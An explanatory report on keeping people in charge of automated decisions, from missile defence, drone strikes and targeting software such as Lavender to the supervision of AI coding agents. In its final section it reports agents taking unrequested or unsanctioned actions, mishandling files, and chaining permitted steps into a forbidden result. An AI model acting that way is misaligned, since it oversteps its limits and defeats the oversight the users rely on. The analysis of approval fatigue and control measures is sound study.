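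Attribution, or working out who is responsible, usually takes far longer than detecting the attack. The computer sending the malicious traffic may belong to someone who does not know an intruder is using it. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also describes criminal specialists who gain a foothold and then hand their access to another group, which does the serious damage. Evidence about the entry may therefore point to the wrong people. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported a breach of an unclassified CIA system, and it was not clear who was behind it.

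An analyst can reconnect a laptop that the software isolated by mistake, but no one can undo the harm if a counterattack shuts down a hospital whose server an intruder had hijacked. If a government launched the counterattack, another government might treat it as unprovoked and respond. Two automated systems could exchange several attacks before officials on either side understood the first. During the flash crash of 2010, an exchange's software interrupted a similar loop by halting trading for five seconds, but no one has the authority to halt two countries' networks.

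The rule for blocking traffic also applies to counterattack, with *C* now standing for the harm from striking the wrong target. Even if a system identified the attacker correctly 99% of the time, automatic counterattack would be worthwhile only if waiting for a person did more harm than one ninety-ninth of *C*. Once the defender has contained the intruder, waiting does very little harm, while *C* could include deaths or a war, so the rule clearly favours waiting. AI can still trace the attack and assemble the evidence, which would help officials decide sooner and with better information.

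## Weapons: missile defence, jammed drones and the choice of targets

A warship may have six seconds to stop a missile, far less than the month a government can take to answer a cyberattack, so the ship's gun has to fire by itself. Advocates of autonomous weapons often start with this case and then extend the argument to drones that have lost their radio link and to software that selects targets. But reaction time doesn't explain why a jammed drone should fire by itself or why a computer should decide whom to attack.

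### Six seconds to stop a missile

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles the ship's other defences have missed. The American Phalanx first went to sea in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy, so this kind of autonomy is much older than modern AI. The Dutch Goalkeeper does the same job and, according to NavWeaps' *30mm Goalkeeper*, handles everything from detection to destruction automatically, including choosing the next target.

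Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* reports that Goalkeeper takes 5.5 seconds from detection to kill against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. It opens fire when the missile is 1,500 m away and destroys it at 300 m. A missile at that speed covers about 680 m a second, which gives the following timetable.

| Event | Distance from the ship | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile | About 4,000 m | 5.9 seconds |
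| Gun opens fire | 1,500 m | 2.2 seconds |
| Gun destroys the missile | 300 m | 0.4 seconds |

The gun needs the whole 1.8 seconds of firing because a damaged missile may still have enough momentum to hit the ship. If an officer took two seconds to approve the shot once the gun was ready, the missile would be 140 m away by the time the first round left the barrel.

The officer could instead press a button to approve while the gun was still aiming, but aiming takes a little under four seconds, which is hardly long enough to check anything. Several missiles may also arrive together. According to NavWeaps, Goalkeeper can track 30 targets, engage the four most urgent, and probably handle two pairs of missiles five seconds apart. A person approving each shot would have to press the button four times in about ten seconds.

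The crew may have more time to act than there is to fire the gun. A radar 20 m above the sea can in principle see a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km, or 40 seconds before impact. In that time, an officer could approve launching a longer-range interceptor or switch the gun to automatic. Earlier detection therefore lets people make some of the firing decisions, though usually not the decision to take the last shot.

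People also decide where and when the gun may fire by itself. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, says that people supervise such defences and can cancel or suspend an attack. CEPA, a security think tank, adds that an operator can change the rules the weapon follows. Nobody can think through a veto in six seconds, so earlier decisions matter more, such as keeping the gun off when friendly aircraft are near.

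When the target is slower, a person has time to check it before the same gun fires. RTX, which makes Phalanx, says in *Last line of defense* that newer versions have control stations where operators can see and identify targets such as helicopters and fast boats before firing. RTX also says that Phalanx stopped a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it would have hit the destroyer USS Gravely, which had more than 300 sailors on board.

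PAX, a campaign group that wants strict limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that these guns have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons (*Increasing Complexity*, 2023). Engineers can describe the target well in advance because very few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship.

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot, a US system that defends a much larger area, had more difficulty distinguishing friend from enemy. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the places they were protecting, and none caused damage. But Patriot also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy one.

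The official review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot had classified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and one as a missile that homes in on radar. It identified several failures:

- The electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly. Exercises had already revealed this, and nobody had fixed it.
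- Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and headquarters, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software.

The automatic procedure suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. The board estimates that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Two mistakes in two million opportunities would be an error rate of one in a million, yet real threats were so rare that the two mistakes made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable.

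The board recommended giving operators more control. But in at least one of the two cases, the crew already had time to decide. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in its 2004 summary of the Tornado inquiry that the Patriot crew had about a minute to choose whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They fired because the screen showed a missile and they had little other information.

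More control would therefore have helped only if the crew had also had better information and different training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing that said officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly aircraft "have atrophied". Bainbridge had warned 20 years earlier that operators of automatic systems lose such skills.

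The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If Patriot cannot fire into a corridor, a tired crew or a faulty classification cannot cause it to shoot down an aircraft there. But an enemy who learns where the corridor is may use it too.

### When the radio link fails

Pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine typically watch video from the drone's camera and steer by radio. Jamming can cut the link, and so can a hill or building when the drone descends towards its target. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, and a drone with no guidance of its own is then likely to miss.

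Developers have responded with software that takes over at the end of the flight. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the link fails. A drone travelling at 100 km/h covers the last 500 m in 18 seconds. A person could easily decide something in that time, but can't send the decision to the drone once the link has failed.

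The pilot has already chosen the target, so the software needs authority only to finish the attack. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target somebody has already defined. But the pilot loses the chance to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view during those 18 seconds.

The reported gains in hit rate from this software are large but not very firm. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says it raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. On those figures, Ukraine would need five to ten ordinary drones to hit a target once, but only one or two with the software. In 2024, Reuters reported a Ukrainian official's estimate that most units hit 30% to 50% of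 the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. The official thought AI could raise the rate to around 80%.

Both sets of figures are estimates from people close to the war, and neither includes a count of flights or a definition of a hit. Companies that sell the software have a reason to quote its best results. The two reports could also depend on some of the same people, so their agreement adds little evidence. A large improvement is still plausible, because a drone that can't see or steer will usually miss.

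Part of the gain probably comes from easier steering rather than resistance to jamming. New pilots often miss because it is hard to steer a fast drone into a moving vehicle, and software that holds the drone on course would help them even with a perfect signal. With a working link, the pilot could have that help and still be able to abort. Nobody has published a comparison of the same drones with and without lock-on when the signal was good, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from easier steering.

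Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. However, the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Within the cable's reach, a commander who can use one of these drones has little need for software to finish the attack alone.

### When nobody has chosen the target

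A drone may lose its link before anyone has found a target. This is a particular problem for loitering munitions, which circle over an area looking for something to attack. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, notes that an operator reportedly has to approve each strike by many of these weapons. The operator can't do that without a working link, so jamming gives armies a reason to drop the requirement.

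If an army lets the drone continue, the software has to choose what to attack. A commander can limit the choice beforehand, for example to tanks within a particular forest during the next 20 minutes. These limits work best where civilians have left and the targets are hard to mistake for anything else. They work badly in a village, where a pickup truck may be carrying soldiers or a family.

The time between the human decision and the strike also matters. Little is likely to change in the 18 seconds after a pilot selects a tank, but in half an hour a crew may surrender or refugees may reach the road. The ICRC argues that commanders must therefore assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for as long as it remains active. They can do that only if the weapon covers a small area for a short time.

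A drone that loses its link could return, land or disable itself instead of attacking. The army might lose the drone and the chance to hit the target, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the target would have done next. Letting a supply truck escape may do little harm, but a rocket launcher that gets away may fire again within minutes.

### Choosing targets faster with Maven

Armies also want AI to find targets, and they can keep most of the speed while leaving a person in charge. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen and suggests targets.

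Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reported that the US military had used Maven to help identify targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Officials said people checked the suggestions. One officer, who described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", estimated that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

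*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found even larger savings in staff. In exercises, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for a targeting operation comparable to one that took more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The two operations were different and 20 years apart, so other improvements probably account for some of the difference. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, by then with Anthropic's Claude built in, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets for American strikes on Iran.

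In all these cases, the army gained speed while a person still approved the targets. Removing that person would save at most 45 seconds per target. If assigning an aircraft and carrying out the strike then takes an hour, the whole process would become about 1% faster. The proportional saving would be larger for a weapon that is already in range of a moving target, but even then a 45-second delay will often be acceptable.

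Removing the soldiers' review might also make the strikes less accurate. According to Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose score could fall below 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since those tests, so Maven may now do better. To know whether the soldiers' review still helps, the army would need new tests, including some in which soldiers see Maven's answer.

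### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most serious allegations about careless approval concern Lavender, an Israeli system. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects in the first weeks of the war. The army reportedly approved its use after a manual check of a sample found it was right about 90% of the time.

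Officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or aid worker, or a man who shared a militant's name. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, as many as 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake.

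The Israeli military denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that an attack is lawful. The reports of brief checks are credible because they come from several people with direct experience. They remain unproved, since those people are anonymous and the army hasn't published records of how long its officers spent checking names or how many they rejected.

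If the report is right, no deadline forced the officers to be so quick, and the pressure for speed seems to have come from a demand for more targets. Checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Working ten hours a day, 100 analysts could finish the longer checks in under three weeks. Some targets would move in the meantime, but officers told the magazine that the army often struck suspects at home, where they returned night after night.

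A person who approves a name in 20 seconds has formal authority, but whether they really decide depends on what they can find out. The ICRC warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that an officer who relies only on the software's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". Automation bias makes this more likely, and the ICRC notes that it is especially strong under the stress of war. To make a real decision, an officer needs evidence that did not come from the software, enough time to read it, and commanders who don't punish refusals.

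An army could test this by adding some wrong names to the list and counting how many its officers reject. If they reject almost none, the army should improve the check or stop using the list, because removing the officers would leave the machine's errors in place.

### Could machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the strongest humanitarian argument for taking the decision away from soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he does not expect machines to behave perfectly, but is convinced they can do better than people in battle.

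As evidence about people, he cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General. About 10% of American soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and about 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. In the same survey, 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Those who were angry or had lost a member of their team were more likely to behave badly.

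Arkin gives six reasons why a machine might do better. It can hold its fire when uncertain, because it doesn't need to protect itself. It may have better sensors, and it can combine more information before firing. It feels no fear or anger. It doesn't have to distort new facts to fit existing beliefs, as people do under stress. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report violations.

Most of these benefits don't depend on letting the machine fire by itself. Better sensors and faster analysis would help a soldier who still made the decision. A robot can report a war crime without having a weapon, and *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020) again proposes this role for machines in teams with humans. A remote operator is in no more danger than a robot's programmer and can also wait before firing, though Arkin worries that distance makes killing easier.

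Fear, anger and distorted thinking are harder to deal with, because they affect the person who decides, even when the information available is correct. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that crew members reported the airliner was descending to attack, even though the ship's computer had correctly shown it climbing.

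A machine could have prevented that attack even if it could only refuse to fire. Suppose a weapon fires only if a soldier and a computer both approve. If the soldier would wrongly approve 10% of unlawful attacks and the computer 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of unlawful attacks would go ahead. The true figure would be higher, because the same smoke or bad intelligence could mislead both. Requiring both approvals would also block some lawful shots, which could get soldiers killed. But it would provide much of the restraint Arkin wants without letting a machine start an attack.

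The ICRC replies that AI can already help people spare civilians. Software can alert troops to civilians nearby, recognise protective emblems such as the red cross, and help planners choose a less damaging weapon. Some armies already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack might kill. According to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, armies can use the same kind of target-recognition software to control a weapon or to advise a person.

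This answers Arkin's argument about precision better than his argument about misconduct, since a soldier who wants revenge can ignore a warning about civilians. But autonomous weapons would not remove human malice either. Commanders would set their limits, and a commander who wanted to kill civilians could set them to allow it, whereas soldiers sometimes refuse orders to kill civilians.

Arkin acknowledges that engineers still have to translate the laws of war into something a machine can apply, and teach it to tell fighters from civilians. He compares imperfect soldiers with a machine that did not yet exist. A fair test would also include soldiers equipped with the machine's sensors, warnings and ability to block a shot, and nobody has run such a test in combat.

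Some objections would remain even if the machine did better on that test. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Sparrow (2016) accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some restricted settings than critics admit, but thinks such targeting may still fail to respect the people it kills. Lawyers also disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether each attack is lawful and can't delegate that judgment to a machine. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* finds no current rule that requires human judgment in selecting and attacking targets.

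### What the rules allow

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attack are exempt.

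The original 2012 directive also required designers to ensure that a drone meant to attack only targets chosen by a person would not choose new ones when communications failed. That rule permits a drone to finish an attack its pilot started.

Governments have discussed international rules for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. Most had wanted a binding treaty, but every country had to consent, and some objected even to the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says that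 Russia blocked formal negotiations. Campaigners called the outcome watered down.

Three days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC (2026)). The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its proposals would treat the systems described here very differently from one another.

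| System | Treatment under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Allowed within limits, with a supervisor who can stop it |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose | Outside the definition of an autonomous weapon |
| Drone that searches for tanks alone | Allowed only for a limited time and area, with no civilians present |
| Drone that searches for people alone | Banned |
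| Software that lists people for an officer to approve | Outside the treaty; the ICRC has separate recommendations for it |

The last row shows a serious gap. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have affected it, because an officer approved every name. The ICRC separately recommends that developers make it easy for users to challenge the software's output, and that armies train users and review attacks afterwards. Unlike a rule that merely requires a person, these measures address the quality of the approval.

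The United States and China have made only broad statements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that neither government included this in a written statement. Being "involved" could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on. The agreement would need much more detail before either country could tell whether the other was keeping it.

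AI companies also set their own limits, which have caused conflict. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. He said current models are not reliable enough, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier.

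OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The contract says the military will not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because Directive 3000.09 leaves so much open, that clause may rule out very little. For now, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, which is a firmer limit because a drone can't use a cloud model while its communications are jammed.

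## Between advice and full autonomy: limits set in advance, reversible actions and slower rules

Programmers who supervise AI agents can end up approving so many actions that they hardly look at any, like the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. An organisation has options between approving every action and approving none. For example, it can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, or it can review a sample of the agent's work afterwards.

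### More actions than one person can check

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and a person could approve each action. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of how coding agents use computing resources, found that 70% of Claude's actions finished in under a second.

Having a person review each action slows an agent down. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 80 volunteers as they approved or refused an agent's requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. Those who saw the instructions, the relevant history and how the two were connected took a median of 33.2 seconds and approved 24%.

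Suppose an agent takes one action every 30 seconds. The time needed to review an hour of its work is:

actions per hour × seconds of review per action

| | Actions an hour | Review at 16.3 seconds each | Review at 33.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 120 | 33 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| Four agents | 480 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours 26 minutes |

A careful reviewer can't keep up with even one agent, and some people run several at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open. If an agent waited for a careful answer before every action, its work would take more than twice as long. The true delay is probably longer, because this estimate uses median review times, and a few long reviews would raise the average.

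### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval requests often stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem called approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring approval of each action by default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. An automated check now allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the new default with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

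The testers added almost nothing to the automated check, since they refused only six commands that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions, but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed nearly two million actions by coding agents, found that 14.7% of users' abrupt interruptions came just after the agent finished a plan, though this step made up only 0.1% of all actions. A plan gives people something they can judge, which a single command often doesn't.

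Unclear approval requests also encourage people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Human reviewers sometimes catch serious errors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which a reviewer stopped an agent's most serious unsanctioned action, though safety depended on that reviewer's vigilance.

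### Does supervising make people less skilled?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's warning about operators who get too little practice. Companies may make the problem worse by training agents on users' approvals, because an agent could learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept.

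One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out.

Evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared how doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures but had no randomly assigned comparison group, so differences between the patients might explain some of the fall.

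A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. But the plausible range extends down to about 23%, so a substantial loss is still possible. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, discusses another study in which doctors appeared to learn from the AI.

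In all these studies, doctors still examined the bowel themselves while the AI pointed out possible growths. Someone who only approves an agent's finished work practises much less, so the results may understate the risk for people who supervise agents.

### Where software developers draw the line

Many developers still want to approve an AI's work before it takes effect. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and classified 1,535 answers by the most authority the developer would give an AI on a particular task. In 74% of the answers, the AI could at most produce work that took effect only after the developer approved it. In 10% it could act unless the developer objected, and in 16% it could act alone.

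Developers were more willing to delegate testing to AI than coding, and typically wanted only suggestions for design, planning and mentoring. They gave AI less authority over tasks they identified with, and more if they had experience with AI tools. These are preferences at one company, so they don't show which arrangement works best.

The answers also don't mean that developers want to approve every action. A developer could let an agent run 200 commands and then review the finished code once. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because people can judge related changes together. Batch review works only if nothing the agent does before the review causes lasting harm.

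### Limits set in advance

If a person decides in advance what an agent may do, the agent can work at full speed within those limits, even when nobody is available. One such limit is a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer from which the agent can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

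Setting limits in advance means giving up what a person would have noticed about a particular case. Some lenders had this problem when their automated systems kept approving the same kinds of car loans after the pandemic began. Designers must also decide what happens when no rule applies. If the agent stops, it may interrupt people constantly, and if it continues, it may do something nobody considered.

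Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each within the limits. Suppose an agent may read confidential invoices, write a summary and send files to an approved accountant. If it copies confidential details into the summary and sends it, the agent had permission for every step, but the accountant now has information the user wanted to keep private. Hossain and colleagues propose tracking where each file's contents came from, so that the limit applies to the result as well as to each step.

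People may also avoid setting firm limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action. A second group relied on an AI that allowed some actions and asked about the rest. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

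Participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who approved each action blocked 60% and those who relied on the AI blocked 54%. The participants who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The few "never" rules blocked every unrequested action they covered.

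The experiment is therefore better evidence against "ask" rules than against firm limits. It doesn't show why people with rules approved more when asked, and some of those people joined after random assignment had ended. Real users also weaken their limits. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

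### Veto windows

A veto window lets work continue when the person in charge is busy or absent. It adds a fixed delay, so it is useless for emergency braking but may be fine for closing a dormant account next Monday.

Giving a person time to object to each action doesn't solve the problem of volume. If four agents take 480 actions an hour and each action waits ten minutes for objections, 80 actions are always waiting. A reviewer who spends 33 seconds on each can check 18 in ten minutes, and the other 62 take effect unread.

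A veto window also fails if the warning doesn't reach anyone. The person may be asleep, or an intruder who controls the agent may start a transfer on Friday night, when staff are away. Silence is a good reason for a wearable defibrillator to act, because it suggests the patient is unconscious, but a finance manager's silence doesn't show whether they approve of a payment. The agent could wait until the manager confirms reading the warning, but then it couldn't act while the manager was away.

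### Actions that somebody can undo

Letting an agent act without approval is much less risky if someone can reverse its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its file edits wrong, and restoring a file takes five minutes. Fixing mistakes then takes an average of three seconds per edit, far less than the 33 seconds a careful review takes. If each mistake instead meant losing 40 hours of work, the average loss would be 24 minutes per edit, and a review would be worthwhile.

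In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) divide agents' actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can reverse. An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the user can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If a company publishes a message by mistake, deleting it therefore doesn't fully undo the mistake once people have read it.

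Undoing a mistake can also destroy other work. If an agent edits a document and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also deletes the colleague's paragraph. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, software that merged the versions preserved changes to separate paragraphs but left overlapping changes for a person to resolve.

Irreversible actions are common. Of 203 tools that change something, Waghmare and Sufi provisionally classed 115 as irreversible. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings with AI assistance, Sufi gave 75 tools the same rating and rated 67 harder to undo.

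Asking for approval only when an action is hard to reverse would still save a lot of time. In recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have asked about 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or 22%. At that rate, for each hour that four agents work, a person could carefully review their requests in about 58 minutes, while reviewing every action would take almost four and a half hours. The recorded tasks weren't mainly programming, so the share for coding agents may differ.

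Most agents can't yet reverse their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a mistake. Even these often restored only the agent's own memory or an unfinished task, rather than reversing a payment or deletion.

Reversible actions can still do serious harm. An agent that shuts down a hospital's records server can switch it back on within a minute, but staff may need a patient's records during that minute. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore recommends sorting actions by both reversibility and impact. Software then blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the least risky and sends the rest to a person.

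### Reviewing samples and exceptions

Checking a random sample afterwards keeps almost all of an agent's speed and most of the saved labour. It can't prevent the first mistake, but it can reveal one that keeps happening. If a reviewer checks a share *s* of the actions and the agent makes *n* errors, the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

A reviewer who checks a 10% sample of an AI's actions has a 10% chance of seeing a single error but an 88% chance of seeing at least one of 20 errors. Sampling is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that gives small refunds, but not for an agent that could delete a company's only customer database.

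Under exception review, a person checks only the cases the software flags as difficult, so they miss any mistakes in cases it doesn't flag. Yan also tested an AI that sorted tools by their consequences so that a user's rules could apply to them. It let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending the cases it was unsure about to a person reduced that only to 11%, because it had been confident about most of its mistakes.

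People who see only exceptions also get less practice with ordinary cases, so they may not recognise an unusual one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers do some of the work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining, but warn that employers could misuse such tests to monitor staff.

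### Who sets the deadline

Some deadlines are physical, such as the time before a car hits an obstacle. Others depend on how fast an attacker moves, and a defender can extend these, for example by dividing a network into sections that are harder to cross.

When rivals set the deadlines, though, each side hurries mainly to keep up with the other, so a common rule can slow them all down. Circuit breakers do this for share traders, and batch auctions could too. Some deadlines have more than one cause. For example, physics determines how long a missile takes to fly 500 km, but two countries can agree to keep their missiles 1,000 km apart.

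### A game in which both sides delegate

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to require human approval or delegate decisions to an AI that acts faster. The table gives an invented score for each outcome, and higher scores are better.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A delegates | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

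If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping approval. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by delegating, and the same is true for B. If both delegate, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both kept approval.

An agreement to stay slow needs a way to detect cheating and a reason not to cheat. Let *q* be the chance of catching a side that delegates and *F* the penalty it then pays. Since delegating gains one point, both sides are better off keeping approval if

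*q* × *F* > 1

If inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the penalty has to be more than 4 points. A common rule-setter, such as a government that regulates both firms, can inspect them and impose the penalty. It can also reassure each firm that its rival faces the same rule.

Rivals without a common rule-setter can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, and either side will delegate permanently if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 4 a round instead of 3 until the other side notices, and 1 a round after that. Cheating benefits the cheater only if it stays secret for at least 11 rounds, so faster detection makes the agreement more stable.

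The scores also depend on what each side fears. If A thinks its own system might start a disaster, it may value delegating alone at only 2. A would then prefer to keep approval as long as B did too. If B felt the same way, each side would need only good evidence that the other was keeping its word, and no penalty would be necessary.

### Escalation between automated forces

Two automated military systems could start a battle even if both worked as designed. Suppose one country's faulty drone strays across a border. The neighbouring country's system shoots it down and jams nearby radars in case more are coming. The first country's system treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer, and the neighbour's system fires back at the launcher. If each response takes five seconds, all of this happens before officials on either side learn that the drone was faulty. Each country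 may have set sensible limits for its own system without foreseeing how the other's would react.

The countries could break this chain by letting machines shoot down incoming weapons but requiring a person to approve any strike across the border. Defenses would still respond automatically to weapons that arrive too fast for a person to decide, and officials would have time to talk before retaliating.

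The main objection is that the slower side may lose. An enemy's first strike could destroy a country's launchers while officials were still deciding, leaving it unable to respond. Hiding or dispersing the launchers would help, because a country that can still strike back an hour later has less reason to automate the decision. But some countries can't afford this, and a small one may have nowhere to move them.

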